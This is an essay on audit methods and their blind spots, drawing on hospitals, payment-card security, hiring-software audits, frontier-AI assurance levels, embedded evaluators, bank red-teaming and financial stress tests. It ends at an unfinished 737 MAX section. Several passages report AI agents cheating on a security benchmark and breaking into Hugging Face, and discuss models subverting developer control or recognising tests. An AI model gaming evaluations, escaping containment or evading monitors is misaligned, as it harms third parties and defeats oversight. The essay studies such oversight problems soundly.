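A private body, usually the Joint Commission, accredits most American hospitals by inspecting them against its standards. State agencies review the rest. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 reviewed only by a state agency. They followed about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over who were admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six common surgical ones. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports the main results.

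| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |

The difference in medical readmissions was statistically meaningful, according to the journalist Carolyn Crist, but patients rated their experience slightly better at the state-reviewed hospitals. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, found the weak result worrying. He said in Wall Street Journal comments quoted by Advisory Board (2018) that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, and that people think they have better outcomes.

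Earlier research had found that accredited hospitals do better on measures of care quality. Goodhart's law would predict better scores with little difference in deaths. But this comparison was between private accreditation and state review. It suggests that accreditation adds little to a state review, and it can't show what would happen to a hospital that nobody inspected.

Defenders of accreditation also have a good deal of evidence. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, and cites a tally in which 135 of 170 articles were favourable. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, lists 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes, five that found no benefit and none that found overall harm. *Association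 between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that in South Korean hospitals, deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack or stroke fell after accreditation. The study compared the same hospitals before and after, so general progress in treatment may explain part of the fall.

Several of the favourable studies compared hospitals by how fully they met the criteria and found lower mortality where compliance was high. The Korean researchers also found fewer deaths at hospitals that met the criteria for patient care. An auditor's detailed findings may therefore be informative even if the certificate is not, because a hospital that barely passed gets the same certificate as one that met every item easily.

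### The claim that compliant firms never suffer a breach

Companies that accept payment cards have to follow a security standard, and outside assessors check the larger ones. Since at least 2006, many companies that suffered a breach have protested that they had been certified as compliant. According to Vijayan (2015), the council that runs the standard rejected these claims. It argued that a fully compliant company cannot suffer a breach, so any company that did was not compliant.

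Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, offered some support. In preliminary results from three years of assessments, no breached company was fully compliant when it was breached. But fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing, so most would have been out of compliance whether or not anyone attacked them.

Finding that none of ten breached companies was fully compliant would be fairly good evidence that compliance helps. Suppose 30% of all companies are fully compliant at any moment and compliance makes no difference to the risk of a breach. Each breached company then has a 70% chance of being non-compliant, and the chance that all ten are is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

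That reasoning depends on assessors looking equally hard at companies with and without a breach, but a breach prompts a thorough search. Suppose the standard has 200 detailed checks and a typical company meets each one 99% of the time, independently of the rest. It would meet all 200 only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). An investigator who went through every check would therefore find at least one lapse at about 87% of companies, even if most of the lapses had nothing to do with the break-in.

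| Breached companies examined | Chance that none is compliant, if 30% of all companies are | Chance that none is compliant, if a thorough search leaves only 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 49% |
| 10 | 3% | 24% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 6% |

Both columns assume that compliance has no effect. The same run of non-compliant companies is much weaker evidence after a thorough search, and the assessor's discretion weakens it further. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Vijayan that many compliance decisions are a matter of the assessor's opinion. A company may also face heavy fines if it is judged to have been non-compliant when the breach occurred.

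The claim is evidence if assessors recorded each company's compliance before anyone knew about a breach, or if investigators searched similar unbreached companies just as thoroughly and found fewer lapses. It is stronger evidence if they can also identify the lapse that let the intruder in. The claim is circular when the breach itself counts as proof of non-compliance, as in the council's version, because "compliant companies are safe" is then true by definition and no breach could count against the standard.

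Even if the council were right about compliance, customers and banks would still have to rely on the last certificate. Litan noted that a company can fall out of compliance just by adding new servers or software. AI developers probably change their systems at least as often as retailers do, so a certificate that was accurate on the day of the audit may soon be out of date.

### New York's audits of hiring software

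New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring software for bias every year and to publish the results. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the software selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each share by the highest group's share to get the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation under a rule of thumb used in federal discrimination cases. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to fix a tool with a low one.

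An audit under the New York law does not measure age or disability bias. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group is over 50. The software rejects everyone over 50, then selects 60 of the younger men and 27 of the younger women. It has selected 30% of all the men and 27% of all the women, so the impact ratio is 0.9 and the audit shows nothing alarming. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically screened out older applicants. The audit also does not measure whether the software picks good employees, and a program that chose at random from a large pool would score close to 1.

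For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as if they were applying for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. A missing report did not prove a violation, because the law applies only if the software weighs heavily enough in the decision, and employers largely decide that for themselves. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

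The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But people in the audit industry, interviewed for a companion study, estimated that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A bad result could help someone sue the employer, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's maximum penalty of about $547,500 a year. The interviews suggest that the published audits are not a fair sample, though they don't prove that employers hid bad results. The published reports also omitted 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous people.

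The city did little to check compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" and the city's compliance reviews inaccurate. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

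Stricter enforcement would produce more published ratios, but they still would not cover age or disability, because the law's drafters chose a narrow measure. A harm can be missing from an audit simply because nobody decided to include it. The gap has little to do with the slow revision of standards, since age discrimination was a familiar problem long before the law.

### Poor adoption or a poor list

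Defenders of checklists can reply that most of this evidence concerns poor adoption. Some hospitals may have bought tools without using them properly, card companies let their controls lapse, and employers kept their audits private. None of these cases shows that a good list fails when a company follows it. The lower death rates at hospitals that met more of the accreditation criteria suggest that following a list can help. Angst and colleagues still consider basic tools such as firewalls necessary.

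The reply is convincing about safeguards but less so about audits. If companies can pass by merely installing a safeguard, an outsider who sees only that a company passed can't tell whether it uses the safeguard. Auditors can partly solve this by asking for evidence of use. For instance, they could ask which alerts a company's intrusion-detection software raised last month and what the staff did about them. A SOC 2 Type 2 report already covers whether controls worked over a period. Such checks make symbolic adoption harder, but they would not have helped the older applicants in the New York example, because the omission was in the measure itself.

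Poor adoption also weakens the case for carry-over. A control can stop an unfamiliar attack only if it works, so sceptics can argue that audits are poor at identifying which companies' safeguards work, without having to show that new threats get around standard safeguards. But neither Angst and colleagues nor Verizon separated familiar attacks from new ones, so we can only infer what their results mean for unlisted threats. If a pass is weak evidence of protection against ordinary breaches, it is unlikely to be strong evidence of protection against unusual ones. That makes it more plausible that unprotected companies pass at a high rate, such as the 90% in the earlier calculation, but nobody has measured the rate for AI developers.

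## The view that audits must change with the threat

Supporters of a third view accept much of the sceptics' case against fixed lists but still expect audits to help. An auditor who may follow up unexpected findings, widen the inquiry or attack the system can find weaknesses that no checklist item describes. In the earlier calculation, 90% of unprotected developers passed when the threat was not on the list, so a pass raised the estimated probability of protection from 50% to only 51%. Suppose a freer auditor passes only 60% of unprotected developers and, because of some false alarms, 90% of protected ones. A pass would then raise the estimate from 50% to 60%. This gain is modest and depends on auditors finding more when they have more freedom.

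### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can't follow up much without access, so Brundage and colleagues start with access. They sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system, mostly through the kind of connection customers' software uses. The auditor gets extra privileges, such as switching off the filters that block dangerous requests, but takes the company's word for most other things. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read records of its decisions, interview staff in several departments and check that customers get the same model the auditors examined. At AAL-3, auditors can examine any part of the company over several years, including the inner workings of its models. AAL-4 is for a company that may be actively trying to deceive. It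 adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams. The paper suggests using it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

| Level | Duration | What auditors still take on trust | What they could still miss | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | Already |
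| AAL-2 | Months or more | That their samples are representative and nobody is deceiving them | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | That their monitoring works | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Very little | Completely novel ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

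Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these estimates very uncertain.

The levels mainly rank audits by how hard it would be to mislead the auditors. An honest company can have the same blind spots as its auditors, and then even very deep access may not reveal the danger. The paper concedes that AAL-3 does not rule out unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques (methods for making models behave as their developers intend).

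Higher levels help indirectly because auditors see more of the company. They may find a research model with wider permissions than the public product, or notice that individually safe components are unsafe together, even if nobody has used the combination in an attack.

### Auditors who change course and certificates that lapse

Suppose an auditor is checking whether departing employees lose access to the model weights, as in the earlier example, and notices in the access logs that an AI agent's account copied part of the weights one night. The agent is not a departing employee, so the checklist has no criterion for the finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to pursue such a lead. They would let auditors choose their own methods, decide what counts as failure and adjust the scope as they learn more. They also call loosely structured red-teaming "essential for discovering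 novel vulnerabilities".

The same paper calls for predefined criteria, methods that another auditor could repeat, and registration of test plans before the results are known. These requirements can limit the auditor's freedom to explore. An auditor could meet them and keep that freedom by registering the planned tests and reporting unplanned discoveries separately. Readers would then know which results came from tests with failure criteria set in advance and which came from an auditor following a hunch.

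The timing of audits would also change under the proposal. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor settings that change from day to day. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed the change. Aviation and information security already have versions of this rule.

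If material changes come at random, once a month on average, the chance of three months passing without one is about 5%. A certificate that stayed valid for a year regardless of changes would be out of date for most of that year. But if it lapsed with every small update, customers would rarely have a valid one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

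A lapsing certificate also may not lapse when a new threat appears, because its conditions are themselves a list. If an attacker invents a new technique while the developer keeps the same model and settings, the certificate would stay valid even though the protection was gone. Incidents at other companies would therefore have to trigger reviews too. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, every developer whose certificate assumed that agents could not leave a test environment would have needed a review. That would protect later targets, but it would have come too late for Hugging Face.

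### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often got access to a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. They could then see how staff use unreleased models and whether the company's monitoring covers all of them.

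Anthropic promised this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same month to match it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The two companies have since made quite different arrangements.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute those redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, in the lowest of three tiers, carries out narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's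 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

On 5 November, METR published its first results from this deeper access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A checklist auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic had set a threshold and compared its models with it. METR's staff needed expertise and a private version of the report to question whether Anthropic's conclusion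 was right.

Outsiders can't check much of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Both organisations were also already looking for the danger being assessed, AI speeding up the development of AI. These results are therefore good evidence that embedded evaluators can challenge a company's judgement, but weak evidence that they find unlisted threats.

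OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and set its own priorities within it. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' control. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. In a statement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it hopes the assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

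The contracts limit how far auditors can adapt to new threats. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. That restriction matters for new threats because a new capability will usually appear in an internal model first. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so someone outside the company's management will see them, but other developers won't be able to learn from them.

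Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but concludes that they fall short of what Altman pledged. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects more strongly, arguing that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation has the final say over much of it. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's own account supports the factual part of the complaint.

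Money can also compromise an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, for its work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. A less obvious danger is that evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff for years may come to share their assumptions, including mistaken ones about where the next threat will come from.

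All these arrangements are voluntary. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that legislation include embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### How banks rehearse an attack

Financial supervisors look for weaknesses more actively. In a threat-led test, a red team attacks a bank's live systems, using current intelligence about the people likely to attack it. The Bank of England started its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by supervisors to carry out such a test at least every three years.

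A bank that tests its outgoing payments, for example, first forms a small control group of staff who know about the exercise. It does not tell the people who defend its network, because they would behave differently if they knew. The control group and the supervisor agree on which systems to include and on a goal for the red team, such as preparing a fraudulent payment without sending it.

A specialist firm then writes the intelligence report. Its analysts might find that a criminal group has been stealing from similar banks by sending false invoices to finance staff and moving through the network with ordinary administration tools. They also examine the bank as that group would, and might find an employee's leaked password and a forgotten server. They use these findings to write a scenario with an attacker, a motive, a likely route and a target.

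The red team follows the scenario for weeks or months, and EU rules set a minimum of 12 weeks for the active attack. Suppose the finance staff ignore every false invoice. The control group can then give the red team a "leg-up", such as access to one employee's laptop, so that the exercise still tests the later defences. From the laptop, the red team finds an administrator's password and reaches the payment system. The defenders notice an odd login on the ninth day but dismiss it as a false alarm.

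Afterwards, the red team and the defenders go through the attack step by step. The bank writes a repair plan that covers the exposed password, the weak separation between networks and the alert that somebody closed too soon. The supervisor follows the plan's progress. TIBER-EU does not give the bank a pass or fail mark, so the bank is less tempted to choose an easy test.

The leg-up is probably the most useful part of the method against new threats. Nobody can write a scenario for an entry route that is still unknown, but a control group can give the red team a place inside the network and see how the remaining controls perform. In the earlier example of an attack with one new step, the outcome depended on whether the other controls failed together. A threat-led test can show directly whether they do, at least for one team and one route.

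An AI developer would need to change several parts of the exercise. The goal might be to copy the model weights, and the control group could plant a marked dummy file for the attacker to take. An AI agent could play the attacker, to cover threats from the developer's own product. Testers could instruct it to leave its test environment and give it a few more permissions each time it got stuck. However, the agent might go further than the testers intended. Tom's Guide notes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. The testers would therefore need stronger containment than the exercise was meant to test.

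Secrecy would also be harder. A bank can keep a test secret from its defenders, but some AI developers use models to monitor other models, and a model may recognise a test from its details. Threat intelligence would draw on a shorter history than the records of bank robbers, though incidents involving rogue agents are no longer rare. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose state is suing OpenAI, counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Testing every three years would be far too infrequent for companies that release several models a year. DORA works because a supervisor can insist on the test and the repairs, but AI developers in the United States have no comparable supervisor. The closest existing exercise may be METR's stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI has provisionally agreed to repeat.

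### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case reverses the usual order of an audit by requiring the company to state a claim about safety, argue for it and support each step with evidence. The auditor then looks for weaknesses. A good case also records the remaining doubts. Britain has long used the method for offshore oil platforms, military aircraft and other hazardous systems.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo shows what an AI version might contain. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to work covertly against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, strong tests don't bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Together, they could support a larger claim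 that OpenAI can safely use the models internally.

The claims depend on one another. A log with no attempts in it is evidence of good behaviour only if an attempt would have left a trace. If Apollo found that a model could plan subversion without visible reasoning, the claim about detection would fail and the claim about internal use would lose much of its support. A checklist with four separate items would count this as one failure out of four, while a safety case can show that the discovery undermines several assurances at once.

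The safety case for the Nimrod, an RAF patrol aircraft, is the best-known example of one that failed. In September 2006, when the safety case was about a year old, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left more than 40% of the hazards in its analysis open. Those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave believed that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The method therefore failed against a threat that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

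Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method is partly at fault. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that agrees with them and overlook the rest, so safety engineers should try to show that it is unsafe. She also found little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer.

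Defenders of safety cases reply that poor practice caused the Nimrod failure. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but with less paperwork and under the name "risk cases", to discourage people from assuming the conclusion. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein proposed a more specific remedy in *Eliminative Induction* (2013). Whoever writes a safety case lists the reasons to doubt each claim and gains confidence only by eliminating them with evidence. This answers much of Leveson's objection, because the writer now has to look for problems. But someone still has to think of each doubt, and a case that answers every recorded doubt well may look complete even though it omits the most important one.

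An independent critic can raise some of the doubts that a developer leaves out. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought that a survey about the use of the model provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size and question framing. They also thought the argument had overlooked a way AI could substantially speed up research. An auditor using a checklist would have needed an item covering that omission to find it, but someone reading the argument could notice it without one. This is encouraging for safety cases, although it is only one review by an unusually expert reader.

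### Open-ended duties, revised standards and licensed verifiers

Regulators can also require companies to look for risks that the rules don't name. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, considering what the model can do and how it tends to behave. They then write scenarios for the risks they identify. The code also calls for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour.

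An auditor can easily confirm that the search took place, but not that it was done well, as with the risk assessments that the ISO standards require. An evaluator could reduce this problem by writing a separate list before reading the company's, then asking about the differences. But if the people who wrote the two lists had the same training and had read the same things, they would probably omit the same things.

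Another approach keeps the checklist but revises it much faster. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines standards, audits and insurance. The company published it in 2025 and updates it every quarter. Certified companies must also undergo regular technical tests. In the earlier example of a slowly revised standard, the newest lesson was six and a half years old on average. With quarterly editions and one month of drafting, the average would be two and a half months.

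Quarterly updates to AIUC-1 greatly improve protection against threats that return, but they don't help the first victim, and an attacker who strikes between updates still has an advantage. Frequent updates also give companies less time to install safeguards properly, so some may adopt them only symbolically, as researchers suspected had happened in American hospitals. AIUC-1 covers agents as products, so a developer's agent could be certified while the company's research cluster remained outside the audit.

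In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license competing private regulators to decide how to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. A regulator could change its tests without waiting for a legislature, and would lose its licence if it missed the government's targets. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted a related plan for independent verification organisations, the model that California adopted in its voluntary scheme.

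The proposal depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. For common harms, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, it could count cases, but catastrophes are too rare for that to work. Suppose there are ten developers and the government accepts one catastrophe per developer every thousand years, but lax verifiers allow ten times that rate. Over five years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 95% under adequate verifiers and about 61% under lax ones. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the verifiers were adequate, and many people could die while the government waited for better evidence. The government would have to judge verifiers by near misses or by the quality of their methods, which brings back some of the problems of judging by a list.

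### Past attackers and lenient auditors

These proposals all depend on auditors recognising a changing threat soon enough to change the audit. Threat intelligence mostly describes what attackers did last month or last year. A red team that copies a known criminal group tests a bank only against that group, and a standard updated every quarter contains lessons from the previous one. The EU's rules on bank tests partly address this by letting one scenario feature a fictional attacker based on expected developments instead of current intelligence.

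Auditors can also give a red team a goal, such as copying the model weights, and let it use any method. Listing what a developer must protect is easier than listing every possible attack, and the red team can devise attacks of its own. But a list of goals can also have gaps. Auditors are more likely to think of protecting a developer's model weights than of protecting other companies' computers from the developer's own agents.

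Audits without a fixed checklist are harder to compare. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic and a narrower scope at OpenAI, so clean reports on the two companies would not give the same assurance. Mother Jones similarly criticizes the arrangements for OpenAI's four assessors, who work under different terms with very different amounts of time and access. An observer would have to read each agreement to judge how much assurance a good result gives, which most customers won't do.

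Letting auditors use their own judgement also gives companies a reason to shop for a lenient one. Suppose an auditor would pass 90% of protected developers and 40% of unprotected ones. A reader who was 50% confident that a developer was protected would be about 69% confident after seeing a pass. Suppose instead that each developer can approach three such auditors, who judge independently, and publish only the best result. Nearly every protected developer would get a pass, but so would 78% of unprotected ones, and a published pass would raise the reader's confidence to only 56%.

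Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping. They also want each report to explain what the auditors excluded and why, including any refusal of access. Apollo and Transluce have secured the right to describe the limits on their work at OpenAI. Such disclosures help readers give less weight to a narrow audit, but they would not reveal the two bad results in the example with three auditors. Companies would also have to announce each audit before it began, so outsiders could notice when a report never appeared.

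## How risk assessment based on past events has fared in finance, aviation and nuclear power

An audit checklist is one way to judge future danger by past experience. Banks, aircraft manufacturers and nuclear plants have long used other methods, mostly statistical models and engineering assumptions. Their successes and disasters give some idea of when the approach works.

### Value-at-risk in calm markets

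In the 1990s, banks began to express the risk of their trading as a single number, value-at-risk (VaR). A one-day 99% VaR of £1 million means the bank expects to lose more than £1 million on only one trading day in a hundred. To calculate it, a bank can work out what its current holdings would have gained or lost on each of the past 250 trading days (about a year) and find the loss that was exceeded on only 1% of those days.

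Suppose a bank holds shares worth £100 million, and over the past year their daily changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5%. Losses then fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average on 1% of days, so the VaR is about £1.2 million. If the market becomes four times as volatile, the true VaR rises to £4.7 million, but the bank's reported VaR will stay near £1.2 million until enough bad days have entered the sample. Banks often use VaR to limit what traders may hold, so a calm year also lets traders take bigger positions.

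If crashes happen on one trading day in 1,000, about 78% of one-year samples will contain no crash. Even a sample with one crash day gives nearly the same value at risk (VaR) as one with none, because the calculation doesn't account for how bad the worst 1% of days are.

Regulators knew that VaR could be too low. International rules from 1996 required banks that used it to set their capital (the money that absorbs losses) to hold at least three times the ten-day figure. That covers a market three times as volatile as the sample, but not the one in the example. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, warned in 1997 that VaR would fail in rare, extreme events. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's finance chief said that the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. The bell curve was wrong, since it makes even one such day practically impossible in the lifetime of the universe.

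In 2009, regulators added a "stressed" value at risk (VaR), which uses data from a year of heavy losses. Later rules replace VaR with the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. These changes address VaR's reliance on data from calm periods and its neglect of extreme losses, but the new measures still rely on data from past crises.

### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A stress test estimates what would happen to a company in a specified disaster, so it need not be limited by data from a calm period. From 2002 to 2008, a US regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, ran one every quarter on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. The regulator had taken almost a decade to develop the test. Three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded in 2002 that a company meeting the standard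 had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters. The government took them over in September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines why OFHEO's stress test failed. The test used a statistical model to predict defaults from facts such as the size of a loan relative to the value of the house. OFHEO estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. The test's disaster scenario also came from past data. The law required OFHEO to base it on the worst losses in a region with at least 5% of the population, and OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. House prices in the scenario rose by 2% over the first ten quarters,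 then fell 11% from their peak. After 2006, national prices fell by almost 18%.

The researchers first gave the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, to rule out the mild scenario as the cause of its errors. The model still predicted that only about 0.5% of mortgages would default within two years, when the true figure was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Borrowers had changed since the older data, in which those who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the model every quarter from the latest seven years of data would have roughly halved its errors after 2006.

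The researchers then calculated when the test would have shown that losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the companies' main business, exceeded the minimum capital the law required for that risk.

| Default model | With OFHEO's price scenario | With the actual fall in prices |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
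| Updated, with extra data such as local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO could have got most of the warning shown in the middle column by keeping the model up to date. The last column requires hindsight, since hardly anyone, including the credit rating agencies, expected prices to fall so far. Frame and colleagues do not consider the mild scenario a flaw in itself, because a test severe enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth.

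Even with the best model and the right prices, the test would have had another gap, because it covered only loans already on the companies' books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. The improved test would still have implied that the companies could survive the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers find implausible. Congress's auditors had advised against including future loans because any assumptions about them would be speculative. An audit of an AI developer has a similar gap if it covers only models that already exist.

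OFHEO had reasons for leaving the test unchanged. The law required the test to be specific enough that anyone with the data could run it, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Any change then required a public consultation and risked a fight with two companies that had powerful allies in Congress. According to Frame and colleagues, this turned the test into a "compliance exercise" and would have let the companies take on risks that the model measured badly. Some critics wanted a better test. The Cato Institute's *Reining Fannie Mae Freddie Mac* proposed improving it to measure interest-rate risk, but the losses that sank the companies came from defaults.

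### Newer bank stress tests and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2009, US authorities tested whether the 19 largest banks could withstand a hypothetical recession, and the Federal Reserve later made such tests annual. The Federal Reserve writes new scenarios every year and runs them through its own models, which it has traditionally kept partly secret. This makes it harder for banks to prepare for the test's formula instead of the risks it is meant to measure. Banks object that they can't challenge models they can't see, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and consulting the public on them. This might help outsiders find mistakes, but it could also make future changes to the models as slow as OFHEO's.

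The scenarios could have included any disaster, but for more than a decade the severe ones mostly resembled 2008, with a deep recession, falling property prices and interest rates near zero. In 2022, the Federal Reserve raised rates from near zero to more than 4% to fight inflation. This was disastrous for Silicon Valley Bank, which had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, because such bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that costs $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth only about $80 if market rates rise to 4%. If rates fall to 0.75%, as they might in a recession scenario, the bond is worth about $107, so the usual scenario would have made the bank look stronger for holding such bonds.

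Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, the day after it announced a loss on bonds it had sold. Regulators closed it the next day. The bank had not yet taken the Federal Reserve's stress test, because looser rules had postponed its first one until 2024. Its failure therefore shows a gap in which banks were tested as well as in the test's scenarios. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had already criticised how the bank managed interest-rate risk, and that the bank had changed the assumptions in its risk model instead of dealing with the problem.

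Assessors again added a danger to their tests after it had brought down a bank. In 2024, the Federal Reserve tried out extra scenarios that included rising rates and a sudden strain on deposits, but the results did not affect how much capital banks had to hold.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

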